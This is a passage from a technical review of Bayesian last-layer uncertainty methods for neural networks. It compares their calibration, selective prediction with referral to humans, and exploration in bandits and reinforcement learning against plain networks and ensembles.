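A plain network reached 79.4% with randomly chosen images and 81.5% with margin sampling, which picks the images whose two most probable classes are closest in probability. With images chosen by epistemic uncertainty, the variational last layer reached 82.4%, the ensemble 84.3% and SNGP 73.9%. The variational last layer's gain over margin sampling was about a third of the ensemble's, but it used only one network.

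Most of the ensemble's advantage came from its greater accuracy, since an ensemble that chose images to label at random already matched the plain network with margin sampling. Across the active-learning tests, total uncertainty usually worked at least as well as epistemic uncertainty. Hofman and colleagues suggest that aleatoric uncertainty is high near the boundaries between classes, where additional labels are useful. A noisy estimate of epistemic uncertainty may be less useful than a simple measure of how close the decision is, even though epistemic uncertainty should in theory be the better guide.

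### Bayesian output layers on the same image features

Thompson and colleagues measured how accurate the probabilities are on familiar images, which detection tests don't measure. They trained different output layers on the same frozen features, which came from a Wide ResNet-28-10, a large image classifier that produces 640 features per image. Accuracy was nearly the same for every method, 96.0% to 96.2% on CIFAR-10 and 81.2% to 81.7% on CIFAR-100, so the differences below come mostly from the probabilities.

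| Output layers | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-10 NLPD | CIFAR-100 ECE | CIFAR-100 NLPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.025 | 0.169 | 0.056 | 0.782 |
| Variational last layer | 0.019 | 0.154 | 0.054 | 0.818 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 0.013 | 0.149 | 0.293 | 1.109 |
| Thompson and colleagues' method | 0.025 | 0.173 | 0.031 | 0.790 |
| Ensemble | 0.032 | 0.249 | 0.084 | 0.880 |

On CIFAR-10, last-layer Laplace had the best ECE and NLPD, and the variational last layer came second among the methods shown. On CIFAR-100, neither beat the plain output layers on NLPD. Thompson and colleagues' method, which calculates the exact distribution of a Bayesian hidden layer's output, had by far the lowest calibration error on CIFAR-100, but its NLPD was slightly worse than the plain output layer's.

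Last-layer Laplace was badly calibrated on CIFAR-100 because it was underconfident. Its calibration error was 0.29, but overconfidence alone could have produced an error of at most 0.18, since it classified 82% of the images correctly. A poorly chosen prior precision could explain this, as it could for the digit classifier that Villecroze and colleagues tested.

The ensemble's poor results are weak evidence against ensembles, because its members shared the same frozen features, which removes much of the variety that independent networks would have. The members may also have been trained differently from the plain output layers, since averaging cannot explain the ensemble's worse NLPD on CIFAR-10. The NLPD of an averaged prediction can never be higher than the average NLPD of the members, so the members must have averaged at least 0.249, whereas the plain output layers scored 0.169.

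### Fine-tuned language models

Language models pose a similar problem on a larger scale. Fine-tuning a model with billions of weights on a few thousand multiple-choice questions often makes it overconfident. Training several copies takes a lot of compute, so a Bayesian last layer is an attractive alternative.

Xiang, Li and Lu (2026), in *Scalable Variational Bayesian Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Orthogonalized Low-Rank Adapters*, applied a variational last layer to Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights. They froze the original weights and trained adapters, which are small additions to selected weight matrices. The standard adapter, LoRA, adds the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 adapter has about 65,500 trainable weights instead of 16.8 million.

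LoRA's additions often use far fewer directions than their rank allows. A common measure of this is the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. If one singular value is 10 and the other seven are 1, the rank is 8 but the stable rank is only 1.07. Xiang, Li and Lu found that LoRA's stable rank came close to 1 and argue that this makes the representations of different inputs more alike, which would make unfamiliar inputs hard for the last layer to detect.

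They therefore used an adapter called PoLAR, which writes the addition as $U \Lambda V^\top$ and trains $U$ and $V$ to have perpendicular columns of length 1. This kept the stable rank higher, and a variational last layer gave better results with PoLAR than with LoRA or two other adapters. But the stable rank describes only the change to the weights. The frozen weights also carry information about the input, so a low stable rank does not necessarily mean the features have collapsed.

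The main experiments covered six datasets of common-sense questions. To test the models on shifted data, Xiang, Li and Lu trained them on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and then gave them other science questions, including college chemistry and physics. The table shows part of the results.

| Training method | OpenBookQA ECE | OpenBookQA NLPD | Chemistry NLPD | Physics NLPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
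| LoRA | 0.083 | 0.49 | 1.75 | 1.94 |
| LoRA, then Laplace | 0.074 | 0.39 | 1.19 | 1.22 |
| PoLAR | 0.086 | 0.48 | 1.56 | 1.61 |
| PoLAR, then last-layer Laplace | 0.062 | 0.39 | 1.42 | 1.46 |
| PoLAR with variational last layer | 0.030 | 0.41 | 1.21 | 1.27 |
| The same, then last-layer Laplace | 0.023 | 0.35 | 1.16 | 1.20 |

Ordinary fine-tuning with LoRA gave very poor probabilities on the college questions. Assigning equal probability to each of the four possible answers would score 1.39, better than the model's 1.75 and 1.94. The model answered 48% of the chemistry questions and 43% of the physics questions correctly, more than the 25% expected from guessing, but its overconfidence on the questions it got wrong outweighed this in the score.

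The variational last layer followed by a Laplace approximation had the best NLPD of the methods in the table, and its accuracy on OpenBookQA was no lower than LoRA's (88.4% against 88.3%). But adding a Laplace approximation to an ordinary LoRA model gave most of the same improvement on the college questions (an NLPD of 1.19 against 1.16 in chemistry and 1.22 against 1.20 in physics). The simpler method was slightly better on the easier part of the ARC science exam, another set of shifted questions (0.39 against 0.42). The variational method's advantage was clearer in calibration on familiar questions.

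Xiang, Li and Lu credit the variational training for most of the benefit. They also state that it beats last-layer Laplace on calibration across all the datasets when both use PoLAR, but their results do not quite support this. The variational last layer alone had a worse ECE than last-layer Laplace on the medium-sized version of WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to (0.088 against 0.083), on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions (0.021 against 0.020), and on college physics (0.156 against 0.138).

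The Laplace step, described as an optional refinement, recalculates the covariance of the output weights from the curvature of the loss at the mean that variational training found. It made a large difference on some datasets, cutting the ECE from 0.082 to 0.039 on the small version of WinoGrande. The variational method may therefore have found good features and mean weights there but estimated their uncertainty less well.

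Last-layer methods also predict much faster than methods that put distributions on the adapters throughout the model. One such method, BLoB, runs the entire language model once for each sample of the weights, and its predictions took about ten times as long. BLoB's NLPD was slightly worse than the full last-layer method's on OpenBookQA (0.37), chemistry (1.18) and physics (1.31), but better on the easier ARC questions after training on them (0.30 against 0.33). In these tests, modelling uncertainty in the adapters did not help consistently enough to justify the slower predictions.

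## Does the uncertainty help decide when to reject a prediction?

Rejecting uncertain predictions reduces errors, but a plain network's confidence usually identifies its mistakes about as well as a last-layer or Gaussian-process method does. Deep ensembles do somewhat better. Few studies test this directly, and most of those use standard image datasets instead of real referrals.

### Weighing errors against referrals

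Suppose an error has a loss of 1 and referring a case to a person has a loss of $c$. If a prediction has probability $e$ of being wrong, accepting it has an expected loss of $e$, so the system should refer the case whenever $e$ is greater than $c$. With $c = 0.1$, it should accept predictions that are at least 90% likely to be right. This assumes the person is always right. If the person is wrong with probability $h$, the threshold rises to $c + h$.

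The rule works only if the probabilities are accurate. Suppose a model gives 1,000 predictions a confidence of 95%, but only 80% of them are right. The system accepts them all, with an expected loss of 0.2 each, or 200 in total. Referring them all would have reduced the loss to 100. Underconfidence also increases the loss. If the model gives 1,000 predictions a confidence of 85% and 97% of them are right, the system refers them all, for a loss of 100. Accepting them all would have reduced the loss to 30.

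When some errors are worse than others, whether to reject a prediction depends on which error is possible as well as on the model's confidence. Suppose the loss is 1 for a missed disease, 0.1 for a false alarm and 0.05 for a referral. A model is 92% confident both when it predicts "healthy" for a patient with an 8% chance of disease and when it predicts "ill" for a patient with a 92% chance. The first patient should be referred, because the prediction has an expected loss of 0.08, but the second should not, because the expected loss is only 0.008.

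A Bayesian last layer affects the decision by changing the estimated probability of error. In the earlier two-class example, a score of 4 gave a confidence of 98% in a plain network and 86% with a Bayesian last layer and a variance of 10. With $c = 0.1$, the system would accept the first prediction and refer the second. The referral is worthwhile only if predictions like this one are wrong more than 10% of the time.

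### Choosing cases for a fixed number of referrals

Many organisations have a fixed amount of staff time rather than a price per referral. If a clinic receives 100 scans a day and its radiologist can check 20, the clinic should send the radiologist the 20 scans whose predictions are most likely to be wrong. Only the ranking of the predictions matters, so the clinic can still choose the right scans with a badly calibrated model.

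For two classes, temperature scaling cannot change which 20 cases are referred. If $z$ is the difference between the two scores and $T$ is the constant, the confidence is $1/(1 + e^{-|z|/T})$, which always rises with $|z|$, so every value of $T$ ranks the cases in the same order.

With more classes, the ranking can change. Suppose one input's top class leads a single rival by 1 point and all others by a very wide margin, which gives a confidence of 73%. Another input's top class leads ten rivals by 3.5 points each, which gives a confidence of 77%. Dividing all scores by 2 lowers the first confidence to 62% and the second to 37%, so the order reverses.

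A last-layer Laplace approximation can change how predictions rank by confidence, even with two classes, because it divides each score by a factor that depends on the input. A score of 4 with a variance of 10 gives a probability of 86%, which is below the 95% for a score of 3 with no variance. If the variance were the same for every input, the ranking would not change.

If a model is right on a fraction $a$ of cases and accepts a larger fraction $k$, at most $a/k$ of the accepted predictions can be right, even if its uncertainty ranks the predictions perfectly. The leaf classifier described earlier was right on 32% of field photographs, so if it rejected a fifth of them, at least 60% of the accepted predictions would be wrong.

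Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, study how far real classifiers fall short of this limit. They attribute the shortfall to noisy labels, limited model capacity, poor ranking, small samples, and a remainder that includes imperfect training and shifted data. In their experiments on images and text, temperature scaling improved calibration but not ranking. Ranking improved only with scores that used more information from the features or combined several models. A last layer's variance depends on the features, so it could in principle improve ranking.

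### Risk-coverage curves

Coverage is the share of cases that a model accepts, and selective risk is the error rate among them. A risk-coverage curve shows the selective risk at each coverage level as the model accepts cases from most to least confident. The area under the curve (AURC) is the average selective risk across these levels, so lower is better.

The table follows two classifiers, A and B, on five cases each, starting with the case in which each is most confident.

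| Coverage | A: case added | A: selective risk | B: case added | B: selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Wrong | 1.00 | Right | 0.00 |
| 40% | Right | 0.50 | Wrong | 0.50 |
| 60% | Right | 0.33 | Right | 0.33 |
| 80% | Right | 0.25 | Wrong | 0.50 |
| 100% | Wrong | 0.40 | Right | 0.40 |

Averaging each risk column gives an AURC of 0.50 for A and 0.35 for B, where lower is better. A clinic that refers one case in five should still choose A, because A's error rate at 80% coverage is half of B's. The two classifiers have the same accuracy, and when a correct prediction is paired with a wrong one, each classifier ranks the correct one higher in half of the pairs. A's AURC is worse mainly because its most confident prediction is wrong, so its risk at the lowest coverage is 100%.

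*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) proposes dividing the number of accepted errors by the number of all cases, including rejected ones. Averaging this quantity over coverage levels gives the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve (AUGRC). The AUGRC is 0.24 for both classifiers in the table's example.

The choice of measure affects published comparisons. Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores on six image datasets, and the top three changed on five of the datasets when they replaced AURC with AUGRC. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, the method with the better AURC was less accurate and worse at ranking correct predictions above errors. The other method made 446 errors, and a few very confident ones accounted for much of its AURC. The images that led to such errors were often ambiguous or mislabelled.

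### Catching errors and detecting unknown classes

An uncertainty score can be used to catch errors on familiar data, catch errors on shifted data, or detect inputs from unknown classes. Researchers often treat these tasks as one, but a score that helps with one can hurt another. Suppose the leaf classifier receives a field photograph of unmistakable blight and a studio photograph of a leaf whose spots could indicate either of two diseases. A score based on distance from the training data would reject the field photograph, which the classifier might well get right, and accept the studio photograph, which it might easily get wrong. The same score would help detect a photograph of a crop absent from training.

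Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, point out that tests of shift detection reward a method for flagging a shifted input even when the classifier gets it right. They compared several confidence scores on all three tasks. None of the methods they took from the literature beat softmax confidence (the highest probability a network assigns to any class) across all the tests.

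One of the scores was the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features lie from those of the training classes. The table compares its AURC with that of softmax confidence for a Vision Transformer, a large pretrained image network that Jaeger and colleagues trained further on CIFAR-100. The tests with unknown classes count every prediction on an unknown image as an error and leave out the classifier's mistakes on familiar images.

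| Test images | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.014 | 0.021 |
| New subclasses of known categories | 0.070 | 0.158 |
| Corrupted | 0.069 | 0.083 |
| Unknown classes from CIFAR-10 | 0.238 | 0.219 |
| Unknown classes from Tiny ImageNet | 0.255 | 0.222 |
| House numbers | 0.456 | 0.470 |

The distance score was better on two of the three sets of unknown classes and worse on everything else. Jaeger and colleagues did not test SNGP or a Laplace approximation, so their results are only indirect evidence about those methods.

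They also found that rounding can put softmax confidence at a disadvantage. The usual 32-bit arithmetic rounds probabilities extremely close to 1 to exactly 1, so those predictions can no longer be ranked against each other. This happened to 82% of the Vision Transformer's predictions on CIFAR-10. With 64-bit arithmetic, the AUROC for separating errors from correct predictions rose from 0.86 to 0.95. A method that lowers confidence could therefore seem to rank errors better just because it avoids the rounding.

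### Tests on photographs

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh's *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) is the most direct test of last-layer methods on a large dataset. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with each of 18 methods, including SNGP, a last-layer Gaussian process without spectral normalisation, and a last-layer Laplace approximation. For each method that gives a distribution over predictions, they tried 14 ways of turning it into a single uncertainty score and reported the best.

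Despite this advantage, most methods' AUROCs for separating errors from correct predictions were within 0.014 of the plain network's. The Laplace approximation and temperature scaling ranked errors no better than the plain network but were much better calibrated. Both could therefore help a system that weighs the risk of an error against the cost of a referral, but would do little for a clinic that can refer only a fixed number of cases. The Mahalanobis score was the best at detecting corrupted images, partly because Mucsányi and colleagues had tuned it on corruptions of the same severity, but it was very poor at ranking errors on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

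They also found that as the corruption became more severe, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 79% to below 25%, but the AUROC for ranking errors barely changed. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC fell along with accuracy. A stable AUROC does not make the system safe, because at 25% accuracy, a system that rejected only a fifth of its predictions would be wrong on at least 69% of the rest.

Hofman and colleagues, whose results on unknown classes appear in the previous section, also tested rejection. They ranked predictions by the entropy of the averaged probabilities, which includes both kinds of uncertainty. The table shows their results converted to AURC.

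| Method | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.073 | 0.007 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.086 | 0.006 |
| SNGP | 0.108 | 0.009 |
| Variational last layer | 0.083 | 0.006 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.084 | 0.007 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.065 | 0.003 |

On ImageNet, the ensemble reduced the plain network's average error rate (AURC) by about a tenth, while SNGP, the variational last layer and the Laplace approximation all increased it. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble more than halved AURC, and the differences between the other methods were tiny. AURC depends on both accuracy and how well the uncertainty ranks predictions, so some of the ensemble's advantage probably comes from making fewer errors.

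The Laplace approximation and temperature scaling both beat the plain network at detecting unknown classes on ImageNet, but both were worse at rejecting errors. Temperature scaling doesn't change the predicted classes, so its worse result must come from ranking the predictions less well. With 1,000 classes, softening the probabilities spreads weight over many unlikely classes. This raises the entropy more for some images than others, and the differences may have little to do with whether the top class is right. Ranking by the highest probability instead of entropy might have reduced the problem.

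DDU avoids the conflict by using two scores. In Hofman and colleagues' tests, it used the improbability of an input's features to detect unknown classes, and ordinary softmax entropy to decide which predictions to reject. Its AURC on ImageNet was 0.072, about the same as the plain network's.

These results are less favourable to SNGP than the account in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, which describes it as matching an ensemble in calibration and in detecting unfamiliar inputs. SNGP could do both and still not reliably give its wrong predictions higher uncertainty than its correct ones.

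### Referring comments to a moderator

Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, tested SNGP in a simulated referral system. They trained BERT, a language model, to recognise toxic comments in Wikipedia discussions, then applied it to comments from about 50 news sites. A simulated moderator reviewed between 0.1% and 20% of the comments and always gave the right answer.

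If a moderator reviews a fraction $\alpha$ of the comments, the accuracy of the whole system is

$$\text{accuracy of the model} + \alpha \times \text{review efficiency},$$

where review efficiency is the share of reviewed comments that the model had wrong. The plain model was right on 92.3% of the Wikipedia comments. If moderators checked 5% of them and 40% of those were errors, the accuracy of the system would rise to 94.3%.

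Kivlichan and colleagues measured how well each model's uncertainty identified its errors, using the area under the precision-recall curve (higher is better). SNGP did only slightly better than the plain model, scoring 0.406 compared with 0.405 on Wikipedia comments and 0.366 compared with 0.358 on news comments. On the news comments, however, SNGP was slightly worse at separating toxic comments from harmless ones, with an AUROC of 0.770 compared with 0.780. The best complete system was an ensemble of SNGP models on Wikipedia and an ordinary deep ensemble on the news sites.

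When moderators reviewed comments for toxicity, the order of review mattered more than the choice of model. Moderation systems commonly send moderators the comments with the highest predicted toxicity. Kivlichan and colleagues instead sent those with the largest value of $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability that a comment is toxic. This raised review efficiency by more than 30 percentage points, although reviewing the most toxic comments first caught more errors when moderators could review a large share. On Wikipedia comments, changing the order improved the system's overall AUROC more than changing the model did.

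This gain does not require a Gaussian process. The value of $p(1-p)$ is largest when $p$ is 50% and falls as the model becomes more confident in either answer, so for a plain network it gives the same ranking as softmax confidence.

Assuming a perfect moderator probably makes referral look more useful than it is. Comments that are hard for a model to classify may also be hard for people, and moderators' errors reduce the benefit of referral. Kivlichan and colleagues recommend testing the system with real moderators.

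### Medicine and fine-tuned language models

In *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift*, Sørensen, Richter and colleagues (2026) trained networks to classify four-second windows of rodent brain and muscle recordings as wakefulness, REM sleep or non-REM sleep. A 24-hour recording contains 21,600 such windows, so referring even 1% of them would give an expert 216 to check.

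Sørensen and colleagues compared a single network with nine ways of averaging over plausible networks, including a last-layer Laplace approximation. They trained on 169 recordings from ordinary mice. The shifted data came from mice with narcolepsy and from three outside laboratories, one of which had recorded rats.

In this experiment, averaging often improved rejection and the detection of shifted recordings and signal artefacts. Ensembles of independently trained networks performed best, ahead of methods that explore the neighbourhood of a single solution, including the last-layer Laplace approximation.

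Averaging did not generally improve detection of windows on which two human scorers disagreed. This disagreement probably reflects ambiguity in the recordings, and a single network's probabilities can already express that ambiguity. If the purpose of a referral is a second opinion on ambiguous cases, an estimate of epistemic uncertainty may add little.

For the large language models in the previous section, the evidence on rejection is mostly indirect. Xiang, Li and Lu improved calibration with a variational last layer, which should help a system that compares the probability of error with the cost of a referral. But better calibration doesn't show whether the model would be better at choosing which questions to refer if a person could check only a tenth of them. Testing that would require risk-coverage curves for the Bayesian model and for a plain one with temperature scaling.

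### When a separate epistemic score could help

One argument for a separate epistemic score is that the reason for a rejection can determine what to do next. Retaking a blurred photograph may resolve the doubt, but a photograph of an unfamiliar disease should go to a specialist, and similar cases should be added to the training set.

Existing estimates rarely separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Mucsányi and colleagues split the uncertainty of twelve methods into these two parts, which had rank correlations of at least 0.78 on ImageNet. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are also relatively rare in the training data, but the researchers estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. Pairing a plain network's uncertainty with the Mahalanobis score worked better, with a correlation of only 0.15 between the two.

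A second score is also useful because a classifier is always wrong about an input from an unknown class, however confident it is. How useful the score is depends on how common such inputs are. Suppose that 1% of inputs come from unknown classes, and a detector flags 90% of those but also 10% of familiar inputs. About 8% of flagged inputs then come from unknown classes. If the classifier is 95% confident in a flagged prediction and well calibrated on familiar inputs, the probability of error is about 13%. With a referral cost of 0.1, the flag changes the decision from accepting to referring. If only 0.1% of inputs come from unknown classes, the probability of error is about 6%, and the system should accept the prediction despite the flag.

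The main counterargument is that a more accurate classifier with ordinary softmax confidence can prevent more errors than a better uncertainty score. When Jaeger and colleagues replaced a small convolutional network with the Vision Transformer on CIFAR-100, accuracy rose from about 73% to 92%. The AURC of softmax confidence fell from 0.070 to 0.014 on familiar images and from 0.289 to 0.069 on corrupted ones. The improvement was proportionally much smaller for unknown classes, where the AURC fell from 0.312 to 0.238 on CIFAR-10 photographs and from 0.533 to 0.456 on house numbers.

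## Does it help agents explore through value and reward estimates?

A Bayesian last layer can help an agent explore when each decision has an immediate result, though comparisons differ on how reliably it helps. The evidence is mixed when rewards arrive many steps later. One last-layer agent learned much faster than a plain network on Atari video games. But the same method failed a test that requires systematic exploration, which an ensemble passed.

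At each step, a reinforcement-learning agent observes a state, such as the image on a screen, chooses an action and receives a reward. The return is the sum of rewards from some step onwards, usually with later rewards counting for less. A value function gives the expected return of each action in each state. An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimated value exploits what it has learned, but it may miss a better action that it has hardly tried. Trying such actions is called exploration, and it usually reduces reward at first. The simplest method, epsilon-greedy, takes a random action a small fraction of the time. It ignores uncertainty, so its random choices are as likely to be an action that has failed a thousand times as one the agent has never tried.

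### Thompson sampling and upper confidence bounds

Thompson sampling draws one plausible model from the posterior and acts as if that model were correct. With a Bayesian last layer that has separate output weights for each action, a step works like this:

1. Compute the features $\phi$ of the current state.
2. For each action $a$, draw output weights $w_a$ from the Gaussian posterior with mean $\bar w_a$ and covariance $V_a$.
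3. Take the action with the highest $w_a^\top \phi$.
4. Observe the reward, add $\phi\phi^\top/\sigma^2$ to $V_a^{-1}$ for the chosen action, and update its mean.

Suppose the posterior gives one action a value of 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and another a value of 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The second action has the higher draw about 35% of the time. If further trials leave its mean at 0.8 but cut its standard deviation to 0.1, that share falls to 8%. Exploration therefore declines as evidence accumulates, without a preset schedule.

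An upper confidence bound has a similar effect without random draws. The agent takes the action with the highest mean plus $\beta$ standard deviations. With $\beta = 2$, the bounds in the example start at 1.2 and 1.8, so the agent tries the second action. Once the second action's standard deviation falls to 0.1, its bound is 1.0 and the agent chooses the first.

Schmitt, Shawe-Taylor and van Hasselt (2023) explain in *Exploration via Epistemic Value Estimation* that the standard deviation must cover only epistemic uncertainty. Suppose one slot machine has averaged a payout of 5 over 10,000 plays, with a standard deviation of 10 between plays, and another has averaged 4 over four plays, with a standard deviation of 4. The averages are uncertain by about 0.1 and 2, so the upper bounds, set two standard deviations above the averages, are 5.2 and 8, and the agent tries the second machine. If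 it used the standard deviations between plays instead, the bounds would be 25 and 12, and it would keep playing the first machine.

### Bandits

In a contextual bandit problem, the agent sees a context, chooses one of several actions and receives a reward. Its choice does not affect the next context. Researchers measure regret, the reward the agent loses relative to always taking the best action.

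*Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown* (Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek, 2018) compared many posterior approximations by using each one for Thompson sampling. No method was best on every problem, but the neural linear model was robust and easy to tune. It fits a separate Bayesian linear regression for each action on the network's last hidden layer. The regression updates after every new reward, while the network retrains only after a batch of new observations. The method then recomputes the features of all past contexts, so the posterior always matches the current network. It also treats the noise variance as unknown, which generally leads to more exploration at the start.

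Many methods that had succeeded in supervised learning did poorly here. Variational inference over all the weights, for example, learns its features and its uncertainty together by gradient descent. In supervised learning it can train until both converge, but a bandit agent has to act before then. Riquelme and colleagues identify these slowly converging uncertainty estimates as a central difficulty. The neural linear model avoids part of the problem because its regression is exact for the network's current features.

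Errors also affect which data the agent collects. If a model gives an action a low reward estimate with too little uncertainty, the agent stops taking that action and never collects the rewards that would correct the estimate. This doesn't happen with a test set, because its inputs don't depend on the model's predictions. Simpler sources of randomness, such as dropout and training on random subsets of the data, substantially improved performance on some tasks but did not solve the hardest synthetic exploration problems.

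One of those problems is the wheel bandit, where contexts are random points in a disc. One action always gives a moderate reward. If the point lies outside radius $\delta$, one of four other actions gives a much higher reward, and the quadrant determines which one. In all other cases, those four actions give less than the first. A larger $\delta$ therefore makes the high rewards rarer.

Harrison and colleagues tested their variational Bayesian last layer on this problem with Thompson sampling. The table shows regret, scaled so that choosing at random scores 100.

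| Contexts with a high reward | Variational, all steps | Neural linear, all steps | Variational, last 500 steps | Neural linear, last 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% ($\delta = 0.5$) | 0.46 | 1.10 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| 19% ($\delta = 0.9$) | 2.54 | 4.32 | 2.28 | 2.18 |
| 10% ($\delta = 0.95$) | 4.82 | 11.42 | 4.16 | 5.44 |
| 2% ($\delta = 0.99$) | 24.44 | 52.64 | 21.05 | 46.42 |

In the first two rows, the methods learned about equally good policies, so the variational layer's advantage came from losing less reward while learning. When only 2% of contexts offered a high reward, the variational layer also learned a much better policy. In that case, a Bayesian linear regression on the raw context, with a diagonal covariance and no network, also beat the neural linear model, with a regret of 37.8. The learned features may therefore have hurt more than they helped when high-reward contexts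 were rare.

The variational method's lead in these results could come partly from better predictions rather than from its error bars, because it trains its hidden layers with a different objective. Comparing it with the same network acting greedily would separate the two effects.

The neural linear model did much worse in *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (Vashishtha, 2026). This version of the wheel bandit had $\delta = 0.9$, a safe reward of 1 and a high reward of 50, and each of five runs lasted only 1,500 steps.

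| Method | Regret |
|---|---|
| Vashishtha's method | 2,803 |
| Bootstrapped ensemble with random prior networks | 4,309 |
| Epsilon-greedy | 6,895 |
| Deep ensemble | 7,990 |
| Neural linear | 9,592 |

Always taking the safe action would lose about 14,000, so the neural linear agent did find some of the high rewards. But it lost more than an agent that explored at random. Each high-reward quadrant came up only about 70 times in a run, which leaves little opportunity to learn useful features. The ordinary deep ensemble also did worse than epsilon-greedy, so the failure was not specific to last layers. The ensemble that did well adds a fixed random network to each member. As described earlier, the same change greatly improved joint predictions of several outcomes.

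Thompson sampling has limits even with an exact posterior. Riquelme and colleagues note that it never takes an action that cannot be the best one, even if the result would reveal a lot about the others. It also ignores how many steps remain, so it may still explore just before the end, when it can no longer use what it learns.

### Why values are harder to learn than rewards

In a multi-step problem, an agent has to estimate returns that it has not fully observed. Q-learning, a standard method, trains a network $Q(s, a)$ to predict the value of action $a$ in state $s$. After a reward $r$ and a new state $s'$, the training target is

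$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'),$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount factor slightly below 1. The second term is the network's own estimate of what will follow. Using such estimates as targets is known as bootstrapping.

Bayesian linear regression assumes that each training output is the correct value plus independent noise. Bootstrapped targets break this assumption because they change whenever the network changes, and an error in the estimate for the next state recurs every time the same step is repeated. Returns measured without bootstrapping aren't independent either, because returns from neighbouring steps share most of their rewards.

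This can make the uncertainty estimate far too small. Suppose a door always leads to a second room whose value is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 1. Going through the door is worth about as much as being in the room, so its value should be about equally uncertain. But after 100 passes through the door, a regression with one feature equal to 1, a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.25 gives a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{401}$, or about 0.05, because it counts 100 copies of one guess as 100 observations. An agent relying on this estimate would have no reason to go back and explore the room.

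The uncertainty about the room therefore has to pass back to the door. An ensemble can do this if each network learns from its own targets. A network that overestimates or underestimates the room's value then does the same for the door, so the networks' estimates for the door differ as long as their estimates for the room do.

The agent also has to explore consistently. If it draws new weights at every step, it may head towards an unfamiliar room and turn back one step later. Keeping the same weights for many steps lets it follow a single plan.

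### Bayesian deep Q-networks

Azizzadenesheli and Anandkumar (2018), in *Efficient Exploration through Bayesian Deep Q-Networks*, applied Thompson sampling with a Bayesian last layer to Atari games. They started from double DQN, a deep Q-learning agent that uses an older copy of the network to help compute its targets. They trained the hidden layers as usual but fitted the output weights by Bayesian linear regression on 512 features, separately for each action. At regular intervals, the agent refitted the regression to stored experience and drew new output weights. This added little computation, since inverting a 512 × 512 matrix took less than a second.

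On almost half the games, the Bayesian agent matched double DQN's score within about 5 million interactions. Its median improvement over double DQN across the games was 300%. The largest improvement was 80,000%, mostly because double DQN scored so little on that game.

The baseline used epsilon-greedy exploration, so the results show an improvement over random exploration, not over other systematic methods. Azizzadenesheli and Anandkumar tried to include other methods in the comparison, including an ensemble of Q-networks, but could not get their implementations to beat a random policy. The two agents also differ in how they fit the output weights. Bayesian regression solves for them in one step, whereas double DQN adjusts them gradually, and this difference alone could speed up learning.

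They also proved that for two related algorithms, regret grows in proportion to $d\sqrt{T}$, apart from logarithmic factors, where $d$ is the number of features and $T$ the number of episodes. The average loss per episode therefore roughly halves when the number of episodes quadruples. The proof requires the best possible value function to be linear in known, fixed features, so it does not cover a network that is still learning its features. Azizzadenesheli and Anandkumar also acknowledge that the bound gets much worse as episodes grow longer.

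The method also does little to pass uncertainty about later states' values back to earlier states. When it computes a target, it uses sampled weights to choose the next action but the mean weights to estimate that action's value. And because the covariance formula leaves out the targets, the error bars are the same however unreliable the targets are.

### A test that requires exploration

Atari scores can rise for many reasons, so researchers also use DeepSea, a problem in which only exploration helps. The agent starts in the top left corner of a grid and moves down one row per step, going left or right. It gets a reward of 1 in the bottom right corner, which it can reach only by moving right every time. Each move right carries a small penalty, and the left and right controls are shuffled from row to row. On a 20 × 20 grid, random moves succeed about once in a million episodes.

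Vashishtha ran several agents on this grid ten times each, for 10,000 episodes per run. Neither the Bayesian deep Q-network nor a plain Q-network ever found the reward. An ensemble of 20 networks, each with a fixed random network added, solved the problem after about 5,200 episodes.

Vashishtha gives three reasons for the last layer's failure. Unvisited states can get features close to zero, which makes their epistemic variance close to zero whatever the prior, as the table for the neural linear model showed. Data from familiar states also reduces the variance of unfamiliar states along any directions in feature space that the two share. Finally, the features change during training, so a posterior built from old features becomes outdated. This last reason applies less to the original algorithm, which recomputes the features of its stored experience each time it refits the regression.

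The test also put last-layer methods at a particular disadvantage, because every agent had a single hidden layer of 20 units, so each action had only about 20 output weights for a grid of 400 cells. With so few weights, plenty of experience in one region can remove the uncertainty everywhere else, as with SNGP's cosines. The Atari agent, by comparison, had 512 features. A wider layer might have done better, but its targets would still have left out the uncertainty of later states.

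The prior also matters. Vashishtha's own method needed only about 600 episodes with one network. It trains that network on a mixture of real and invented transitions and keeps the resulting policy fixed for a whole episode. The invented rewards average 0.5, while real rewards are almost always zero or slightly negative, so unexplored states look attractive. When the invented rewards averaged zero, the method never found the goal on the same grid. The Bayesian deep Q-network's prior also has mean zero, which may partly explain why it failed. But the ensemble succeeded without an optimistic prior, so one isn't always necessary.

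Schmitt and colleagues used a single network with a Gaussian distribution over all its weights. They estimated a diagonal covariance from running averages of squared gradients, a method similar to the diagonal Laplace approximation. The agent draws one set of weights for each episode and also uses sampled weights to compute its targets. On a 30 × 30 DeepSea grid, it collected the reward in an average of more than 70% of 10,000 episodes over 30 runs, while a plain Q-network failed.

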